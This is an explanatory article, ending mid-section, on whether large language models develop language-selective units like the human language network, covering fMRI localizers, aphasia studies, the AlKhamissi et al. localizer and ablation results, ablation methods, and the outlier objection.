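# Language-selective units and emergent modularity in large language models

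## The human language network and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. The same network can make a verb agree with its subject, add two numbers, read computer code and work out what a character in a story wrongly believes. Engineers do not usually assign these tasks to separate parts of the model, and researchers study whether separate parts form anyway. A language-selective unit is a component of a model that responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Emergent modularity is the division of a network into specialized parts during training, without anyone designing it.

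The idea of language-selective units comes from neuroscience. Adults have a set of brain areas that respond to language and little else, and other areas that respond when they do sums or think about other people. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, took the test neuroscientists use to find the language areas and ran it on 18 models. Others have since used different methods to compare models with brains.

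### Finding brain areas by their response

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Blood flow rises where neurons are active. A functional localizer is a short fMRI experiment with two conditions that match as closely as possible except in the mental process of interest. The researcher keeps the voxels whose responses differ most reliably between the two conditions.

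The standard localizer for language comes from Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*. Their volunteers read sentences such as "the dog chased the cat all day long" and strings such as "boker desh he the driles ler cice fristy's". Both require looking at letters and sounding them out silently, so those processes largely cancel in the comparison, leaving the processes of looking up word meanings and combining them. Because sentences might also hold attention better, volunteers in a second experiment had to remember the items as well. Gibberish is harder to remember, so this task should draw more attention to the gibberish, yet the maps looked much the same. The method picked out 13 candidate regions, each present in at least 80% of the volunteers, and needs only 15 to 20 minutes of scanning. Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A 3.5-minute-long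 reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*, have since shortened the scan by showing each word for a fifth of a second.

Sentences have both word meanings and grammar, and the non-word lists have neither, so a voxel that responds to only one of the two can still pass the test. The 2010 experiments also included two conditions that have one without the other: scrambled real words, which keep the word meanings, and "jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. The work on language models uses both conditions too.

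In an older approach, researchers look in the same anatomical place in every brain, but functional areas sit in slightly different places in different people. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, compare the problem to sampling the Gulf Stream, which leaves the American coast at a point that can shift by a hundred kilometres, so a ship must first find the current by its temperature. Language areas also lie right beside areas with other functions. If researchers average many brains point by point, a point inside one person's language area can fall in a neighbouring area in another's, and the average shows a blurred region that seems to have several functions. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, attribute much of the earlier confusion about where language sits in the brain to this blurring.

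Current studies start from a few large search zones and choose voxels within them separately for each person. For example, *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* keeps the 10% of voxels with the highest t-values in each zone. A t-value measures the size of a difference relative to its noise.

Saxe and colleagues add that researchers must not use the same data to select a region and to provide evidence about it, a rule that matters just as much for models. Otherwise, a chance fluctuation that got a voxel selected also counts as a finding. They also allow that a region that can be found reliably may be only a landmark. Further tests are needed to determine whether it is a real functional part.

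### Three networks

The language network consists mainly of frontal and temporal areas, in the left hemisphere in most people. It responds to speech, writing and signing, and is active both when people produce language and when they understand it. According to Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, it responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any non-linguistic input or task they report, including music, arithmetic and thinking about other people's minds. They find that every area in the network is sensitive to both grammar and word meaning. The network responds as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a connected passage, so other areas must link sentences into a story.

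The multiple demand network lies in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. Its defining feature is that it responds more strongly to hard tasks than to easy ones, across tasks that otherwise have little in common. It responds to the sum 601 − 3 + 2 whether written in digits or spelled out as a sentence, and *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* reports that it also responds when people read programs. Grammatically difficult sentences increase activity in the language network but produce almost no response in the multiple demand network. The multiple demand network does not handle all reasoning, though. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) found that it responded when people inferred a rule from examples but did not respond more to harder syllogisms than to easier ones. Syllogisms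 engaged a different set of frontal and parietal areas.

The theory-of-mind network, mainly at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and along the brain's midline, becomes active when people consider what someone believes, wants or feels. It does not respond to faces or descriptions of a person's looks. *Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* describes a localizer for the network that contrasts stories about a false belief with stories about a false physical state of affairs, such as an outdated photograph. Something misrepresents the world in both kinds of story, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. The network also contributes to language in use, for example when a listener has to recognize sarcasm.

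### Reasoning without language

Activity in a brain area during a task does not establish that the area is necessary for the task. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* reports that judging the meaning of pictured events activates the language network somewhat, yet people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still make these judgments. To learn what an area is needed for, researchers have to study what happens when it no longer works.

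Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with large left-hemisphere lesions. The men heard or read sentences such as "the man killed the lion" and chose between a picture of that event and a picture with the roles reversed. None scored above chance. Out of 100 spoken sentences they got 49, 32 and 38 right, where guessing would give about 50. Their basic calculation was still intact, including on problems such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, which, like the sentences with roles reversed, contain the same elements in a different order. They could also solve expressions with brackets, where working from left to right gives the wrong answer.

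Kean and colleagues applied the same approach to logic by testing two people with severe aphasia. In one task, the participants saw a list of numbers and its transformed version, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. One solved 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, about as well as healthy volunteers. On puzzles with a missing geometric pattern, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their age.

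These results are strong, but they come from very few people. The 2005 and 2026 groups may overlap, since both include a patient S.A. with the same rare cause of injury and a matching age. The patients could not attempt the syllogisms because they were verbal, and the pattern puzzles mix deduction with rule-finding. The cases show that an adult can reason without much grammar, but all of these people learned to reason long before they lost their language, so it remains unknown whether a child could learn to reason that way.

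### How separate is the language network?

Some neuroscientists reject the idea of a separate language network. In *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) call the localizer circular because researchers define the network by its response to language and then report that it is selective for language. They also argue that a separate network appears only when researchers average over many linguistic processes, each of which is spread across the entire brain.

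The charge of circularity is the weaker of the two. The localizer guarantees a stronger response to sentences than to non-words, but the claim of selectivity rests on responses to arithmetic and music, which the localizer does not determine. Researchers can also find the network without any language contrast. Cory Shain and Evelina Fedorenko grouped brain regions solely by whether their activity rose and fell together, using 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people (described in Stanford's *Potential language-specific brain network identified*). One group matched the location of the language network in earlier work and responded strongly to language and little else. They found a very similar group after excluding all data from language tasks. Much of this evidence comes from Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT, which also contributed to some of the model studies. However, Salvo, Anderson and Braga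 (2025), in *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions*, start from a similar network that researchers can trace by correlated activity and that overlaps closely with the areas active in reading.

The objection about averaging is harder to dismiss, since each of these maps combines responses to many sentences over several minutes. Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning depends on language. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, an fMRI study of native signers, argues that linguistic processes support logical reasoning and that some supposedly non-verbal tests, such as arranging pictures into a story, draw on inner language. The separation of language from reasoning in adults looks well supported, but it is still disputed, so a model can't simply be marked right or wrong against it.

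### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, used the brain's division between language and thought to judge models on two kinds of competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns: how words are built, how they combine and what they mean. Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which takes reasoning, factual knowledge and a grasp of other people. Writing "the keys is on the table" is a formal error, while writing in perfect English that the keys will float if they fall in the lake is a functional one.

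In 2023 Mahowald and colleagues judged models surprisingly good in formal competence but spotty in functional competence. That assessment is now out of date. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models, which averaged 85% on language tasks and 81% on physical reasoning, their weakest domain. Mahowald and colleagues' other proposal has held up better. They suggested that a model that uses language as people do would need both competences, and that this could require mechanisms specialized for formal competence to emerge, separate from those that serve functional competence. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that if ordinary training does not produce this separation, engineers may have to build it in through new architectures or training methods.

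### What there is to measure in a transformer

The models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers, a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads it and adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, a typical layer performs two updates on the vector *x*:

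*x* ← *x* + attention(*x*), then *x* ← *x* + MLP(*x*)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has multiple attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. In "the keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb.

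The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) processes each token's vector *x* separately and contains thousands of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, using its input weights *w*, and applies a fixed nonlinear function *f* to get its activity, *a* = *f*(*w* · *x*). It then adds *a* times its output weights, *v*, to the stream. Its activity therefore determines how far it moves the vector along the fixed direction *v*, and at zero activity it adds nothing. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

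A "unit" is one number computed inside the model, and studies differ on which numbers they use. AlKhamissi and colleagues use the coordinates of the residual stream as it leaves each layer, so a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units. Han and colleagues use MLP neurons. The choice affects what a result means, because a residual-stream coordinate holds the sum of everything that earlier layers have written there, while an MLP neuron's activity comes from a single computation. Neither is much like a voxel, which pools a vast number of biological neurons. Units within a layer also have no anatomical arrangement. Their numbering is arbitrary, so unit 500 in one model does not correspond to unit 500 in another that was trained separately. Researchers who want to compare models unit by unit have to match units by their responses or their effects.

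### Disabling units

Ablation is the language-model equivalent of a brain lesion. While the model runs, the researcher overwrites the activity of chosen units and measures how much worse the model performs. The replacement can be zero, the unit's average activity, or its activity on a different input, and this choice can change the result. Unlike a stroke, which damages whatever tissue the affected blood vessel supplies, an ablation overwrites only the chosen units, and the researcher can undo it and test other units in the same model.

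If ablating a set of units ruins a model's grammar but not its arithmetic, the two abilities may depend on different units, or grammar may just be more fragile, so that any comparable damage would impair it first. A double dissociation, in which ablating a second set of units ruins arithmetic but spares grammar, rules out fragility alone as the explanation. In people, some patients with aphasia can still calculate, which is one half of the pattern. Damage to the multiple demand network lowers fluid intelligence, which is evidence for the other half.

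Han and colleagues think such tests bear on the larger question of whether the brain's division of labour is something intelligent systems tend to develop or an accident of biology. Brains have to save energy, and using separate areas for separate tasks may be one way to do so. A language model's training does not penalize it for keeping many units active. The experiments test whether a network trained only to predict the next token still comes to depend on different units for grammar and for reasoning, so that a researcher can disable either set without impairing the other ability.

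## Finding language-selective units by contrasting sentences with non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave their 18 models the same text that neuroscientists give to volunteers in a scanner. Half of it is 240 twelve-word English sentences, such as "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy". The other half is 240 strings of twelve invented words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs elibonce polved ro op ummosite comblision". The models belong to seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. All are small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

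### Scoring a unit

The researchers ran each item through a model and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They used only the vector at the final token, which can carry information from all the earlier tokens through attention. Each unit therefore has 240 values for sentences and 240 for non-words.

They then compared how far each unit moved from zero in the two conditions. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which applies the same procedure to a different contrast, explicitly describes taking the absolute value of the activity before comparing. A unit with activity of −1.2 for sentences and −0.8 for non-words therefore scores the same as one with 1.2 and 0.8. A unit at about +1 for every sentence and −1 for every non-word string would distinguish the two perfectly but score close to zero, because its distance from zero hardly changes. The method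 finds units that move further from zero for sentences, and can miss others that carry information about the difference.

The score is the *t* from Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages that allows one group to vary more than the other:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the unit's average activity for sentences and for non-words, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both conditions. Then

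*t* = (1.2 − 0.8) / √(0.25/240 + 0.25/240) = 0.4 / 0.0456 ≈ 8.8

This *t* is far higher than chance would produce. If no unit in a model had any real preference, and the units were independent, the highest *t* among 131,072 of them would be only a little above 4. A high *t* shows that a difference is reliable, but the difference can still be modest. The two averages in the example are 0.8 standard deviations apart, so if the values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen sentence would activate this unit more than a randomly chosen non-word string only about 71% of the time. Because *t* also grows with the number of items, the same unit would have a *t* of 4.4 with 60 items of each kind instead of 240.

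Finally, the researchers ranked all the model's units by *t* and kept those at the top. Llama-3-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units, so the top 1% is 1,310 units. The top 1% is 368 units in Gemma-2B and 2,048 in Llama-2-13B.

The procedure selects a fixed percentage of units, so it always returns a "language network" of the same size. It would return 1,310 units even if every unit in the model responded more strongly to sentences by the same amount, or if none did. Evidence of specialization therefore has to come from how the selected units behave on new material, not from the selection itself.

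The measurement also differs from the one in the scanner. In *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023), volunteers saw one word at a time for 450 milliseconds each. Blood flow changes slowly, so a voxel's response pools activity over the whole sentence, while the model's score depends only on its activity at the end. Some brain studies also leave out the division by noise. For example, *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) measures a voxel's selectivity as the difference between its two responses. In a model, that measure would favour coordinates with large values, and dividing by the noise removes this advantage.

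### Where the units lie

AlKhamissi and colleagues mapped the top 1% of units in all 18 models and found that these units cluster in certain layers. The maps look similar before and after instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests), so the clustering seems to come from the original training on text.

They also calculated a selectivity index for each layer, which does not depend on the 1% cut-off. Testing 131,072 units at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 6,550 by chance, so they first corrected for the number of tests. They then added up 1 − *p* for every unit that still passed, where *p* is the probability of getting a difference that large by chance, and divided the total by the number of units in the layer. Each passing unit adds between 0.95 and 1, so the index is close to the share of the layer's units that reliably distinguish sentences from non-words.

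AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, found that most of the units they selected in Llama-2-7B and GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, were in the last layers. They recorded activity at four points inside each layer, which gives Llama-2-7B 524,288 units, and kept the 4,096 most language-selective.

A cluster of selected units in these maps shows where the difference between sentences and non-words is most reliable, not where the model processes language. The model may have computed the difference well before that point. If an early layer adds something to coordinate 500 of the residual stream that distinguishes sentences from non-words, the difference stays there through the later layers unless one of them cancels it. The same coordinate can then appear in the top 1% at several depths, although only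 one layer produced the difference.

### Responses to four kinds of word string

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the selected units with the four conditions that neuroscientists use to separate word meaning from grammar. None of the sentences or non-word strings came from the set used to select the units.

| Condition | Example | Word meanings | Grammar | Response of the human language network |
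|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | the speech that the politician prepared was too long for the meeting | yes | yes | strongest |
| Scrambled words | in because new robbery soon every angry directions Tracy morning | yes | no | intermediate |
| Jabberwocky sentences | after the bonter melivered the perlen he messed to weer on colmition | no | yes | intermediate |
| Scrambled non-words | was during cusarist fick prell pront the pome villpa and wornetist she | no | no | weakest |

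Averaged over ten of the models, the language-selective units responded in a pattern similar to the brain's. Three random sets of units from each model responded in a different pattern, so the brain-like pattern is not how just any part of a language model responds to these strings. Because the published pattern is an average, it does not show whether each of the ten models has it.

The scrambled non-words in this test are closer to English than the strings in the localizer. They come from shuffled Jabberwocky sentences, so they still contain real function words such as "was", "the" and "she", while a localizer string such as "ot momp vo detlerence" contains none. This makes the test somewhat harder to pass than a repeat of the original comparison.

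The units also responded more weakly to arithmetic equations, C++ code and random character sequences than to natural language. These inputs had the same number of tokens as the sentences, so length does not explain the difference. The result parallels the human findings on arithmetic and computer code. However, all the linguistic material was in English, so the experiment cannot distinguish units tuned to ordinary English prose from units tuned to language in general. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* lists consistency across languages among the main characteristics of the human network. Including sentences in Turkish or Mandarin would have been a stricter check.

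To find out whether the models rely on these units, AlKhamissi and colleagues went on to ablate them.

### What else differs between a sentence and a string of non-words

Sentences differ from strings of non-words in familiarity and predictability as well as in grammar and word meaning. Their words are familiar, and a reader can partly guess each one from those before it. For a language model, the tokenizer also splits the two kinds of string differently, which has no counterpart in the brain.

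Most models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its list of tokens by repeatedly joining the pieces of text that most often occur side by side. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare or invented ones break into several, so twelve non-words usually make a longer input than twelve real words. AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input to at most twelve tokens, which makes the lengths similar but introduces a new difference. If each invented word takes three tokens, the model gets only the first four words of the string. The final token, the only one that counts towards the score, can then be a fragment from the middle of a word, while the final token of a sentence is more often a whole word. Some of the selected units may respond to this difference.

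The fragments also carry some meaning. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) cites a finding by Haslett and Cai that words sharing a token are more closely related in meaning than words sharing an equally long string of letters, even when they have no meaningful part in common, as with "purse" and "bursary". People also find traces of meaning in invented words. In experiments where they judged whether a string was a real word, they were slower and less accurate on an invented word that followed a word it seemed related to. *Pseudowords as probes* reports that language models show little of this sensitivity to the parts of invented words. A control string like "elibonce polved" may therefore carry less meaning for a model than for a person, so the same localizer may measure a somewhat different contrast in each.

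The four conditions seem to offer a way to separate these explanations. Scrambled real words are as familiar as the words in sentences and break into much the same tokens, so neither familiarity nor tokenization should make the response to sentences stronger. The same reasoning applies to Jabberwocky sentences and scrambled non-words, since both contain invented words. But familiarity and tokenization could explain the entire difference between the responses to scrambled real words and scrambled non-words.

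Predictability is harder to separate from grammar, because scrambling a sentence destroys both. A verb is likely after "the speech that the politician", but almost anything could follow "in because new robbery". Models learn by predicting the next token, so many of their units are probably sensitive to predictability. A direct test would compare equally grammatical sentences that differ in predictability, but AlKhamissi and colleagues report no such test. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compares grammatical sentences with ungrammatical counterparts, which removes most of the difference in familiarity and tokenization. However, the ungrammatical word is usually also the less expected one.

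### The same profile without training

Testing an untrained network is a more demanding check. Its weights are random, and it has learned no grammar, word meanings or expectations about what comes next. Any difference between its responses to sentences and non-words must therefore come from the input and the network's architecture.

In their study of untrained networks, AlKhamissi and colleagues built a very small one called SUMA ("shallow untrained multihead attention"). It rescales the token vectors and passes them through an attention layer with 512 heads, then repeats this once with the same random weights. They used the localizer to select 4,096 units, then presented the four conditions. Averaged over five random starting points, the selected units matched the human profile, responding most strongly to sentences and least to scrambled non-words, with the other two conditions in between.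 Selected units in an untrained copy of GPT2-XL had a similar profile.

In control tests, units drawn at random from the untrained networks did not have the profile, and neither did selected units when the researchers replaced BPE with a whole-word tokenizer. BPE is the only part of these networks shaped by real text, since its token list reflects which strings are common. Much of the profile in an untrained network therefore seems to come from how the tokenizer divides common and rare strings.

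This weakens the argument from the four conditions. SUMA is untrained and has not learned any grammar, but it still responds more to sentences than to scrambled words. The two sets of items must therefore differ in some other way that random weights can respond to, such as which tokens come last or how often a token recurs. If such differences can produce the ordering in an untrained network, the same ordering in a trained model does not establish that its units respond to grammar.

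AlKhamissi and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They point out that people are also sensitive to how common a word is, and they count the tokenizer's sensitivity to frequency as one reason the networks resemble the brain. They suggest that the human language system may itself be a fairly simple encoder that supplies general-purpose features to other systems. That is possible, but it would change what the localizer measures. A unit that mainly responds to how common its input is would count as language-selective under the localizer's definition, though few people would say it specializes in grammar.

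They also ran a finer comparison, which looks at the pattern of activity across units instead of the average level. To compare sentences (*S*) with Jabberwocky (*J*), they split each condition into halves and correlated the patterns. Leaving out a standard rescaling of the correlations, the measure is

*r*(*S*₁, *S*₂) − ½[*r*(*S*₁, *J*₂) + *r*(*S*₂, *J*₁)]

This measure is high when two sets of sentences produce more similar patterns than a set of sentences and a set of Jabberwocky sentences do. In the human language network, patterns differ more between conditions that differ in word meaning than between conditions that differ in grammar. SUMA's selected units had the same bias, again only with BPE. But in the trained GPT2-XL, a random sample of units did about as well as the selected ones. On this measure, the resemblance to the brain is spread across the trained model, so it does not single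 out a language network.

The selected units in SUMA can still be useful for language. The researchers froze the network, fed the activity of these units into a single trainable transformer layer, and trained that layer to predict text from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 22.2 with the selected units as input, 30.5 with the output of SUMA's final layer, and 60.3 with the raw token vectors. With two trainable layers, the differences were smaller, and the perplexities were 16.5, 20.8 and 20.2 respectively. The researchers did not test a random set of units from across SUMA, so the benefit might come from combining activity from several stages of the network rather than from the particular units selected.

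Training does affect the units themselves. The top 4,096 units lay mostly in the last layers of the trained models but were scattered through the untrained ones. In the trained GPT2-XL, the top 16 units were enough to reproduce the human profile across the four conditions, while the untrained version needed a large number. A brain-like profile averaged over hundreds or thousands of units is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything about language, and the same profile in the top 16 units is better evidence.

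## What breaks when language-selective units are removed

A unit that responds strongly to sentences may not be necessary to the model. To test whether the selected units matter, AlKhamissi and colleagues disabled them in 10 of their 18 models and retested the models on English.

### Ablating the most selective units

The researchers set the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of units to zero. In Llama-2-13B, that is 256 to 2,048 of 204,800 units. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units drawn at random from the rest of the model and averaged the results of three draws. Some of those random units may also respond more strongly to sentences, so the comparison could slightly understate the difference.

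They used three standard benchmarks. SyntaxGym has 30 sets of tests of sentence structure. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, in which a small change makes one of two sentences unacceptable. GLUE has eight tasks that require broader understanding, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a passage answers a question. The model's answer to each item is the option it gives the higher probability, so a damaged model can score points even if it can no longer write a sentence. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP.

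The table gives the average score on the three benchmarks, in percent, for four of the models and for all ten together.

| Model | Intact | 0.125% language-selective | 0.125% random | 1% language-selective | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 75.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
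| Average of all ten | 73.3 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Zeroing 0.125% of the units lowered the ten models' scores by 12 points on average when the units were language-selective, and by less than half a point when they were chosen at random. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report these effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It was 0.8 for the language-selective units, which is large by convention, and 0.1 for the random ones. With 1% of units zeroed, six of the ten models scored between 49% and 56% on BLiMP, so they barely distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

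The effect differs a lot between models. Gemma-2B lost 24 points when the researchers zeroed 46 units. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 1.6 points from zeroing 163 units, and its SyntaxGym score rose by a fraction of a point. Zeroing 1% of Llama's units did less damage than zeroing 0.125% of Gemma-2B's.

The damage is also visible in what the models write. Given "The quick brown fox", all the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without the top 1% of language-selective units, Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote "of An O of An O of". When a random 1% of units was removed instead, nearly all the models shown still finished the sentence correctly, though Gemma-2B wrote "lamb" in place of "dog".

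Within GLUE, the ablation hurt performance far more on judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than on QNLI and WNLI, two tasks about what follows from a text. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that QNLI and WNLI may rely on other units. Another possible explanation is that the weaker models' scores on some tasks had little room to fall, since most GLUE tasks offer only two answers and GPT2-Large averaged 45% on them before any ablation. Telling praise from complaint takes more than grammar, so the damage to sentiment judgments suggests that the removed units do more than process grammar.

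As AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge, this experiment provides at most half of a double dissociation. A model without its language-selective units cannot understand its input, so it fails any task given in words, including reasoning tasks. The men with aphasia studied by Varley and colleagues could show that their arithmetic was intact because they could still read "59 − 13". A comparable test for a model would use bare equations, to which the language-selective units respond only weakly, but AlKhamissi and colleagues report no such test. Han and colleagues later found neurons whose ablation impairs language while largely sparing reasoning.

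### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

AlKhamissi and colleagues remove units by setting them to zero, which is the simplest kind of ablation, but zero is not a neutral value. Suppose a coordinate of the residual stream stays near −5 on every input, so the later layers were trained only on values near −5 there. If setting the coordinate to zero lowers performance, the model may have needed the information in that unit, or the unit may have held no useful information and the later layers failed because their input was unlike anything in training.

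Mean ablation replaces a unit's activation with its average, which removes the variation between inputs but preserves the unit's average level. It can still create states that the model doesn't normally produce. For example, if a unit is always either +1 or −1 and averages 0, mean ablation sets it to a value it never otherwise takes.

Counterfactual ablation, also called activation patching, replaces a unit's activity with its activity on another input. For example, a researcher can run a model on "the keys on the cabinet" while overwriting some units with their values from "the key on the cabinet". If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", those units carried the subject's grammatical number. Each replacement is a value the unit takes on a real input, although the combination of values may still be new to the model.

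Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, show how much the choice can matter. They found that a few numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B the largest is above 2,000, while a typical one is about 0.2. The researchers overwrote only these few numbers, once, in the layer where they first appear:

| Model | Replacement | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five question sets |
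|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama-2-7B | zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama-2-7B | mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | none | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama-2-13B | mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. The huge values hardly vary from one text to the next, so they carry almost no information about the input, but the model can't work without them. Sun and colleagues found that they act as a fixed setting for attention. Attention heads put most of their weight on the tokens that hold these values, often just the first token of the text.

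A second likely reason zeroing them is so destructive is that it distorts how the model rescales vectors. Before each attention or MLP block reads a token's vector, the model divides the vector by its overall size. In Llama-2-13B, two huge coordinates account for nearly all of that size at the first token, so zeroing them makes every other coordinate there much larger than usual after rescaling. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the test on more models and found that some are far less fragile. Zeroing raised perplexity above 10²⁴ in one model but only to between 7 and 13 in another.

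Replacing activations with counterfactual values can do more damage than zeroing them. Han and colleagues compared all three kinds of ablation on MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model. The pattern of which abilities suffered was the same each time, but the loss on language tasks was 19.6 points with counterfactual values and 8.5 with zeros. This makes sense for MLP neurons, because a neuron set to zero adds nothing to the residual stream, while one set to a counterfactual value pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Zeroing a residual-stream coordinate removes far more than zeroing an MLP neuron does.

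### The outlier objection

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle argue that AlKhamissi and colleagues may not have found a language network. Some units in language models are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Hanna and his co-authors expect a method based on differences in activity to pick out these outliers simply because all their values are large. Models also depend on these units so heavily that even storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. Zeroing them would damage everything a model does, including language.

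The first step of the argument does not hold for *t*, the score that AlKhamissi and colleagues used. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 also multiplies the difference between its two averages and both standard deviations by 20, so *t* stays the same. Large activity alone would have gotten a unit selected if the researchers had ranked units by the raw difference instead.

A large unit can still get a high *t* if it is also steady. Take a unit that averages 20.2 for sentences and 20.0 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both conditions. With 240 items of each kind,

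*t* = (20.2 − 20.0) / √(0.04/240 + 0.04/240) = 0.2 / 0.0183 ≈ 11

This is higher than the 8.8 of a small unit that averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words with a standard deviation of 0.5, although the large unit's activity changes by only 1%. Setting the small unit to zero moves it 2.4 standard deviations from its average for sentences, while setting the large one to zero moves it about 100 standard deviations. The localizer would correctly identify both units as distinguishing sentences from non-words, but the harm from zeroing the large one would have almost nothing to do with that distinction.

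Nobody knows how many of the selected units are like this, because AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report how large the units' activations are. Outlier features, which are coordinates that are large at many tokens, are better candidates than massive activations. The largest massive activation in Llama-2-13B is steady enough, averaging −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, but massive activations in that model occur only at the first token, and the localizer uses activations from the last. Sun and colleagues counted 10 outlier features in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

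The random control only partly answers the objection. By Sun and colleagues' definition, each of the 25 outlier features in Llama-2-13B is large in at least a quarter of the 40 layers, which makes at least 250 units. A random 1% of the model should therefore include two or three of them on average, yet random ablations cause a drop of only 2.9 points. So zeroing a couple of outliers is not enough to severely damage the model. However, the selected set could contain many more. It could also contain the same coordinate in layer after layer, whereas random draws are scattered, so later layers may write the lost value again.

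Some of the scores look as if a few critical units were responsible. Llama-2-13B still got 75% on BLiMP without its top 512 units but only 51% without its top 1,024. Gemma-2B lost almost nothing when a random 0.5% of its units were zeroed but lost 9 points when a random 1% were, while no other model lost more than 3. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes similar collapses. Masking a handful of neurons reduced scores to zero on every task tested, and performance fell abruptly rather than gradually. Garbled text is therefore poor evidence that an ablation has damaged a language system in particular.

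A fairer control would zero units with activations of the same size in the same layers. A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), adds the least active units as a second comparison group, but these match the outliers even less well than random units do.

Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would be simpler still, since it barely changes a unit whose activation is large and steady. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report this either. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports the closest test, on units selected by comparing grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. Replacing these units' activations with their means reduced performance by 7.88%, slightly more than the 5.82% for random units. The paper used a different contrast and different tests from AlKhamissi and colleagues, so its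 result doesn't settle what mean ablation would do to the units they selected. It does give a reason to doubt that the gap would stay as wide as 28 points against 2.

### Core linguistic regions

Other researchers have looked for a language system in a model's parameters instead of its activity. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned Llama on six languages and looked for the parameters that changed least, on the theory that the foundations of language should not change when a model learns a new language. Disturbing the 1% of parameters that changed least raised perplexity to nearly 100,000.

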